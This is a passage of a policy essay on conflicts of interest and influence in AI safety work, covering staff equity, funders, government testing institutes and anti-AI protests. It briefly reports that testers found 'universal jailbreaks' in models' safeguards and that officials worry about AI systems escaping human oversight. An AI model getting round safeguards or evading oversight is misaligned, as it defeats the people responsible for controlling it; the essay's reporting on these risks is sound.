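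Closeness also has benefits. Reiss (2014) points out that regulators on good terms with an industry can get better information and more compliance from it, and that hostile relations have also led to very bad results. METR could not have investigated OpenAI's break-ins without OpenAI's cooperation. But METR admitted that needing this cooperation affected its judgment calls, which is unusually direct evidence that access can influence a report.

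### Experiments on self-serving judgment

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, tested whether having a stake changes how people read evidence. They gave pairs of participants documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to settle before legal costs used up the money. Participants playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, although both had read the same documents.

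In a later version, 28% of pairs failed to settle when participants learned which side they were on before reading the documents, compared with 6% when they learned afterwards. This suggests that much of the bias from having a stake arises while people are taking in the evidence. Someone who decides before joining an AI company what would make them oppose a release is better placed to judge this fairly than someone who decides after a year there.

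Telling participants about the bias didn't reduce it, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Of the pairs who made a list, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of those who hadn't.

The experiments used short sessions and small payments, so they can't show how much bias a large shareholding would cause over several years. Unlike the mock litigants, safety staff also often know more than the other side. But the results do undermine a common defense. In an online discussion, one Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares didn't seem to affect their decisions when they argued for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the experiments support this.

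### What revolving doors do

Evidence on career dependence is mixed and comes mainly from studies of officials who later work for the industries they dealt with. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when firms were recruiting. Hope of a job would explain that pattern, but personal loyalty to one firm wouldn't.

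Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. On average, those who later joined private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. However, lawyers based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

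Officials may also be worth hiring for their contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

An evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company probably has mixed incentives. Finding a serious flaw in a model is a good way to impress the company, so ambition could make the evaluator test more rigorously. But it could also make the evaluator less willing to recommend that the company stop training its next model, because that would impress the company less.

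### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI used employees' shares to control what they could say after leaving. A termination letter from that year (OpenAI, 2024) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose any vested "units", a form of equity the employee had already earned. The release also barred statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, required the employee to keep its terms secret, and let OpenAI take back the units if the employee broke those promises. The employee could still give information to government agencies, but could not criticize the company to journalists or the public.

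Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter, who said the ban on criticism was for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents with such terms carried the signatures of Altman and other executives. The signatures make his account harder to believe, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely.

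On May 23, about a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticizing them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The speed of the reversal is good evidence that publicity caused it.

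These agreements affected what people said more than what they believed. Someone who signed could see OpenAI's faults and still be unable to mention them, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

### What Anthropic's employees own

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, calculates that at that price employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 staff. The average is misleading because early employees own much more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. Fore's figure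 for the last group is at least 400.

Suppose a researcher owns $10 million in shares, and delaying a model by six months would cut the share price by 5%. Arguing successfully for the delay would cost the researcher $500,000. Few people in any safety profession have had so much of their own money depend on the advice they give.

But the public listing also made it easier to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A researcher with $1 million in the bank depends less on the next paycheck and can threaten to resign more credibly. Selling shares therefore reduces both an employee's financial interest in the company and their dependence on the job. Recent hires who are still earning their shares have the most reason to stay quiet.

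Anthropic's governance is meant to limit this bias at the top. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing to go public, describes a trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees, who generally elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people who would lose the most money from a costly safety decision can still overrule the trustees.

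### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). The letter puts little weight on money as a source of bias. It describes something closer to cultural capture, in which a group's belief in its own good intentions makes its conclusions hard to question.

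The argument starts from the premise, which Zarkesh considers sincere, that the world is better off if people who understand the dangers of advanced AI help build it. If Anthropic is more trustworthy than its rivals, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and then for weakening any safety commitment that might put it behind. Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains how Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to pursuing AI that improves itself. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

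This reasoning gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its competitors, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify racing it. Individuals also have a motive to justify their work. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work they were proud of might have made the world worse, and recognized the extent of their motivated reasoning only after leaving.

In the letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for its alignment research, for embedding outside evaluators and for delaying the training of its next model. But Zarkesh thinks the company has sped up the race and hampered cooperation between companies and with China.

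Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals might be accurate even if it is convenient, and Zarkesh's hundreds of conversations since leaving, including some with people at other AI companies, could have introduced new biases. The best way to test the letter's claim is to see how Anthropic responds when a rival cooperates. Zarkesh offers the example of OpenAI, which recently published figures on how well its base models predict text. Companies usually guard these figures closely, and sharing them could help companies agree on a pace. If Anthropic's staff would have praised the same disclosure from their own company but dismiss it from OpenAI, that would be evidence of bias. Zarkesh acknowledges that a skeptic could still object that OpenAI may favor this measure because it would gain from it.

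### Reducing the bias

Safety staff could refuse shares or sell them quickly. This removes the financial interest but not the other three routes to bias. It is also expensive, and if only safety staff were expected to do it, their jobs would pay far less than jobs making models more capable. Joe Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic's shares for now, partly to have money to donate and partly for his own freedom and security. He said he might give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

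Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Fore values each stake at about $19.9 billion, so each co-founder would keep about $4 billion. A pledge reduces the personal gain from a higher share price, but someone who plans to fund good causes with the shares still has a reason to want the price to rise. That reason may be harder to resist than greed because it feels unselfish.

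Holding shares can also make an employee more persuasive inside the company. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that colleagues might listen to someone who could say they too would lose money from a safety measure. The reader thought this wouldn't work with the public, who struggle to tell what is in a company's interest and often assume that warnings are good for business. This is a reason for different rules for different jobs. An engineer trying to persuade other engineers might do better with shares, while someone who certifies to the public that a model is safe should have none.

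Employees can also commit publicly to resigning if something specific happens, such as the company releasing a model that fails its own published test. Others can check whether that has happened. A commitment to resign if the company "stops caring about safety" is less useful, because the employee has to decide whether it has happened, using judgment that may have become biased.

Whistleblower protection addresses the fear of retaliation, but ordinary laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries safety staff is legal. Outside audits reduce the company's reliance on its own employees' judgment if the auditor decides what it examines and doesn't need the company's goodwill to get its next job. For regulators, Moss and Carpenter recommend bringing in independent experts and appointing devil's advocates. The Johnson administration's doubters, who were tolerated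 but had little effect, show how the second idea can fail. A devil's advocate probably needs some power, such as the right to delay a release until managers have answered objections in writing.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Donors pay for much of the work outside companies and governments, so they influence which strategies people can pursue. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

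| Source of money | Known figure | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | About $336 million for AI safety by 2023, including about $46 million that year | Technical research, policy research and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | About $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI | A mixture of research, policy and advocacy |
| Future of Life Institute | A cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million in 2021 | Research grants, policy work and public campaigns |
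| The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Technical research |

The Open Philanthropy figures come from Stephen McAleese's 2023 overview of the field. The amounts in the table cover different periods and can't be added together. The cryptocurrency gift, for example, was a single donation whose value depended on when the institute sold it. AI companies don't report what they spend on their own safety teams, and many wealthy people give through funds that don't reveal which donor paid for which grant. Any precise split between research, policy and campaigning would therefore be a guess, though research has clearly received far more than protest.

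Funders have also had close ties to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, so the grant was an inside strategy. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later married Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president, and went to work there. Her share count in the company's filing includes about 264,500 options and stock units held by her spouse, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

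Disclosing its ties to OpenAI let others discount Open Philanthropy's judgment but couldn't correct any bias in it. The grant bought some influence. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and voted to remove Altman in 2023. But Altman soon returned and Toner lost her seat, so the influence failed when it was first seriously tested. By then, the grant had helped pay for OpenAI's growth and made the company look more responsible.

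Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz reportedly moved his shares, worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, still pursued an outside strategy after investing by signing the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause.

### Whether funders starved outside work

Some campaigners believe these ties explain why public pressure campaigns got so little money. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that the AI safety community was too close to the companies, especially Anthropic, to support a movement against them. Funders have given other reasons. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, on top of the money spent. Late that year Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, listed several kinds of work that Moskovitz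 and Tuna's foundation had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Concern about reputation explains that list better than loyalty to AI companies does.

US tax law also discourages private foundations from funding lobbying. But it allows them to fund lawful marches and public education, so it explains only part of the gap.

Open Philanthropy funded The Humane League and similar groups in its work on farm animals, so it had no general objection to outside pressure on corporations. It was more cautious about AI, perhaps because of friendships with people at the companies, or because it reasonably believed that only the companies could do the necessary research and that attacking them would end their cooperation. It is impossible to tell which from the grants alone. Open Philanthropy did not avoid public appeals altogether, since in 2022 it gave more than $5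 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Funding had become more varied by 2026. Governments were paying for more technical research through the Alignment Project and commitments to LawZero. ControlAI had grown enough to brief hundreds of legislators, and political donations had also grown.

Anthropic's IPO could change the field far more. If its employees gave 1% of their $232 billion to AI safety in one year, they would give about $2.3 billion, or 50 times what Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2023. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a new public benefit fund, though much of that may go to other causes.

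A campaign group that wants Anthropic to stop training larger models might soon have to ask Anthropic's employees for money. Some would probably give it, as Tallinn has given to groups that oppose what he invested in. A greater danger than refusal is that groups soften their demands before applying, which would leave no rejected application as evidence. Donors could reduce this danger by making long grants with no conditions on what the group says, or by letting people with no shares in AI companies choose the recipients.

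## The record of safety specialists in government

A government job doesn't come with shares in an AI company, and it can let a safety specialist help write rules that bind every company. But the specialist's influence depends on ministers or a president, whom an election can replace.

### Ways into government

Safety specialists enter government by several routes. Some become civil servants, who draft rules and advise ministers. On a secondment, a university or nonprofit lends an employee to a government agency, sometimes while still paying their salary. A fellowship places someone in an agency or a legislator's office, usually for a year or two and often at a donor's expense. Other specialists join advisory bodies while keeping their outside jobs, or work at technical institutes, which hire researchers to test AI models.

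Most of these positions limit what a person can say. British civil servants must serve whichever government is in office, and US law restricts federal employees' political activity. An official who thinks a minister is making a disastrous mistake can object privately or resign, but can't organize a march. Advisers have more freedom, though governments can more easily ignore them. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI companies.

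### How a specialist can shape a rule

A government that wants developers of dangerous AI models to report their safety tests first needs a specialist to define which models count. President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act both used the amount of computation needed to train a model. For a typical language model, this is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not the US order's 10²⁶. Whether its developer has extra duties therefore depends on a technical choice that few voters would notice.

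Safety specialists in government help decide what to test, who runs the tests and what result should cause concern. Without those decisions, a rule that requires "adequate testing" does little to constrain a company that can define "adequate" itself. Specialists may also run the tests and explain the results to ministers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Ministers still have to decide whether such a result justifies a new law.

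### The dispute over Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs policy fellowships. Critics said the fellows could steer legislators toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased decisions, and could promote licensing rules that favored the leading AI companies. They also objected that Open Philanthropy, the fellows' main funder, had ties to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

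Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Defenders could also point out that Congress had long used outside fellows because it had little technical expertise of its own. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

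The reporting showed that one donor had paid for much of the advice reaching Congress. That is a reasonable concern even if every fellow was honest, because a donor can influence advice by choosing which kinds of experts to fund, without giving instructions. But the reporting didn't show that fellows changed what legislators did. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably already more interested in AI, so finding that they later proposed more AI bills wouldn't show that the fellows were the cause. A better test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. The licensing that critics feared has not arrived. President Trump's AI order of June 2026 includes an explicit statement that it creates no licensing requirement, according to the American Institute of Physics.

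### Britain's AI Security Institute

Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. That April, it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

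Access is voluntary, as a minister confirmed in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute can't order a company to delay a release, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. It also keeps much of its research private, which makes its influence harder to judge.

The clearest results are fixes to companies' safeguards. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says that the UK's AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic, found dozens of vulnerabilities, and worked with developers to fix them. Adam Beaumont runs the institute, so this isn't an independent account, but the companies' continued cooperation suggests that they find the tests useful. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, the time the institute's staff needed to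 find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system remained vulnerable, though. Companies also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so the institute can't take credit for the whole change.

The institute has also advised Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, called for international agreement on human control of AI, and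 proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defense and the protection of public services.

The timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted Burnham's statement. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies. A parliamentary committee had recommended similar principles two weeks before the statement, a cyberattack had just hit the work and pensions ministry, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister credits the institute, the companies and other leaders.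 The letter is better evidence that he trusted the institute than that it changed his mind.

The institute has had less effect on what the law requires of companies. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* notes that Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said companies would have to share test data. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that the government's legislative program still had no AI bill in May 2026. By October, ministers were considering using a cybersecurity bill to help protect essential services from AI systems that escape human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

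### The US order and the testing center

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above the 10²⁶ threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of it. RAND's reported role is stronger evidence of specialists' influence than the placement of fellows, because it concerns the text of a rule. But Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the regular reporting regulation it proposed in September 2024.

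The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at about the time of Biden's order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It survived under the Trump administration, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credits its survival to support from both parties, industry and the public, though he was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to continue. In May 2026 the center expanded its testing agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the expansion as part of a White House turn toward safety.

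The center's leadership was much less stable. That April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director and replaced him within days. A department official said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic (cited in MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

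The center has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists new draft guidance on testing, so the report's claim that the center had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. The public has mainly lost independent information about American companies' models.

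### Safety specialists and the Trump administration in late 2026

By late 2026, the administration wanted some of safety specialists' knowledge but did not trust many of them. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's official description of the center, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. A bioweapons specialist can easily work within that mandate, but a specialist worried mainly about future systems escaping control would have to show that the risk is already demonstrable. The summer's break-ins may have made that easier.

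White House control over the center has grown. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money and attention. Both could happen, since a specialist might brief the president's advisers more often but be unable to tell anyone else what the tests found.

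Links to Anthropic were a particular problem. The Pentagon blacklisted the company early in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reports that tensions seemed to ease after the company's chief executive met White House officials. The June order asked companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days of early access to new models, and AIP reports that the White House had abruptly dropped a version said to be stricter. The administration's September accord with leading companies also relied on voluntary commitments.

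### The EU AI Office and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act set binding requirements for general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy resisted them in late 2023, partly to protect European developers. The advocates behind the act's testing and transparency rules worked inside regulatory bodies, according to Transformer. The act took effect in August 2024, and the European Commission set up the AI Office to oversee general-purpose models.

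The act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies and campaign groups. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks (including loss of control), set limits on acceptable risk, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in another way that it complies.

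The code is probably the most direct route by which safety specialists have turned their ideas into legal expectations for frontier AI companies. It may not have made the companies safer, because several had already published similar safety policies and part of the code may have described what they were already doing. The main benefit may be that dropping such a policy now carries a legal risk.

Other parts of the act have been less secure. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission refused. That November it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on which systems count as high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory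 Outlook* (2026). The proposal didn't postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### Expertise from the companies

Governments often recruit from the companies they need to understand. The British institute has hired from OpenAI and Google. It pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, so some gave up far larger salaries to join. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed his financial conflict of interest, but companies could still gain undue influence over the institute in other ways.

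Governments also lose expertise when they exclude such people. The US center lost a director who had learned how two frontier companies worked by working at them, reportedly because of one of those jobs. In Britain, Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She served under Keir Starmer and then Burnham before stepping back from both full-time roles in September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

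### What lasted

| Gain | Legal basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty for large models | Executive order | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| US testing center | Commerce Department decision | It survived, with a narrower mandate and less independence |
| UK institute | Government decision | It kept its testing role under three prime ministers from two parties |
| UK promise of binding rules | Party manifesto | The government had introduced no AI bill by May 2026 |
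| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | They took effect on schedule |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Statute | The Commission proposed a delay before most of them applied |

A statute makes a policy slower to reverse, but legal form alone doesn't explain this pattern. Trump could end the reporting duty on his own, whereas the Commission could change the EU's AI Act only if the European Parliament and member states agreed. Yet part of the Act came under pressure before it applied, while both testing bodies survived a change of governing party without a statute to protect them.

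Party support matters most for rules that restrict companies. Biden's reporting requirement lost presidential support when he left office. But support from the governing party wasn't enough in Britain, where Labour won a large majority in 2024 and still didn't introduce its promised AI bill.

The best explanation for the testing bodies' survival is that they were useful to whoever was in power. Ministers and presidents of any party want to know whether a model can help someone attack a hospital or build a weapon. The US center's taskforce on national security risks, which dates from the Biden administration, had grown to include more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. But six cases are too few to tell whether usefulness or luck made the difference, and it is easy to call an institution useful after it has survived.

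Being useful to the government can also preserve an institution while changing its work. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse. The US center changed more, becoming the industry's main contact in government and then publishing less about American models. A specialist who joined either body to reduce the risk of losing control of AI could keep the job but have less time for that work. Sustaining that work probably requires a law that specifies what the body must test and publish, but officials can't campaign for the political support needed to pass one.

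## Protest, hunger strikes and civil disobedience against AI companies

Unlike officials and most safety staff, outside activists can organize marches against AI companies. Between September 2025 and November 2026, protesters held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices, marched past them, blocked their doors and occupied a lobby. Most of these protests were small, and it is hard to find a company decision that any of them clearly changed.

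### The protests and who counted them

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Days later, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, while Reichstadter continued for about a month.

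The larger protests came in 2026.

| Date | Place | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google | Chief executives publicly support a pause | More than 300, according to the organizers |
| March | San Francisco | Companies promise to pause if their rivals do | Nearly 200 |
| July 11 | San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The same | "Hundreds" (a reporter) or "low hundreds" (a marcher) |
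| August 10 | OpenAI's Washington office | Politicians "Dump Big Tech" | More than 30, of whom police arrested 13 |
| October 20 | About 50 US cities and campuses | A freeze on AI development while Congress writes rules | About two dozen outside OpenAI, according to a reporter |

Marches in several cities followed on November 14.

The London figure comes from a press release by PauseAI (2026), which had reason to overcount, but one marcher independently guessed about 300 too, with a plausible range of 200 to 500. For July 11, Hunter's *Photos* (2026), written for a local news site, reported "hundreds", which could mean anything from 200 to 900. The number of cities is an even rougher measure of turnout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the October walkout in San Francisco, where about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI. If every location had drawn that many, the national total would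 have been about 1,200.

PauseAI UK says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months, from fewer than 50 people in early 2025. At that rate, they would take nearly seven more years to reach a million people, the size of a march in one of the group's scenarios. The group expects an AI disaster to bring people out sooner. The San Francisco protests have not grown steadily, though different groups organized them and the October one was on a Tuesday.

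Even accurate counts would leave out much of what matters, including whether 300 people at one march and 200 at the next were mostly the same people, whether any of them later called a legislator, and what an executive watching them thought.

### How the groups differ

| Group | Main demand | Tactics so far |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause on frontier development until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe | Legal protests and lobbying |
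| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each major company to pause if the others do | Marches |
| Pull the Plug | An end to social harms from current AI products, and democratic oversight of them | Marches and public assemblies |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development and federal regulation | Rallies and walkouts |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AI smarter than people | Blockades that risk arrest |

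Of these five, only Stop AI has made breaking the law a regular tactic. Two other groups, the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT (which campaigns against OpenAI), carried out the August occupation. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that students occupied the building's lobby for two hours before police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. In a statement, one organizer complained about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' money in elections, but didn't mention AI escaping human control.

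Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026, also has a broad base. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. KQED reported signs about data centers' water use at Irreplaceable's October rally, where an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke.

Such alliances bring in more people but make the message harder to control, as Anton Leicht had warned. PauseAI UK thought its London march with Pull the Plug succeeded in uniting people worried about present harms with people worried about extinction. But one marcher, who had come because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone, thought most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies. He didn't like supporting that message by being there, and said he probably wouldn't attend another march organized with a group he disliked. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned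 out in equal numbers, but another attendee guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one.

### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. The condition is meant to answer the objection that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

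The demand of the Stop the AI Race march persuaded the writer Robin Sloan, who is wary of protests and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praises the demand as a definite objective that the companies could conceivably meet. Someone can also support it without expecting extinction. Sloan's main reason is that companies are releasing a powerful and poorly understood technology faster than anyone can make sense of it, and that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb even today's models.

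Anthropic had already come close to agreeing. Sloan quotes a post from the company's Anthropic Institute saying that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would depend on systems for checking that rivals had really stopped, and the post promised research to help build them.

The promise is easy to make partly because it may never take effect. If six companies must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all six will agree is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The chance could be higher because one company's agreement would probably encourage the others, but a single holdout would release everyone else. An executive could therefore make the promise as safety-washing, confident of never having to keep it. Spending money on verification or letting inspectors into a data center would be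 better evidence of sincerity.

### Stop AI's blockades in court

Wynd Kaufmyn and other Stop AI activists blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn locked the company's doors. At trial, the activists argued that the race to build superintelligence endangers humanity. The jury was not convinced that this fear justified breaking the law, according to *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026) from the Israeli news site ynet. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail.

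The jury could have reached this verdict without thinking AI was safe. Jurors could accept that superintelligence might kill everyone but doubt that locking one company's doors would prevent it, or think the activists had legal ways to object.

Kaufmyn reported to jail on August 14, 2026, the day after she turned 69 (Shugerman, 2026, *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI*). News outlets as far away as Israel and Jordan covered the sentence, which suggests that accepting punishment can attract attention out of proportion to the number of people involved. But the headlines, such as Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), were mostly about Kaufmyn rather than the demand, a problem Just Stop Oil also had in Britain.

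### Looking for a company's response

Hassabis has come closer than most executives to doing what a protester asked. By the time of the London march he had said he would support a pause in principle, as PauseAI noted when calling on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. Trazzi had asked him for a similar commitment five months earlier. The timing is consistent with the hunger strike having influenced him, but it is at least as plausible that he already held this view and said so when asked. An internal message or a colleague's account linking his answer to the strike would make the case for its influence much stronger.

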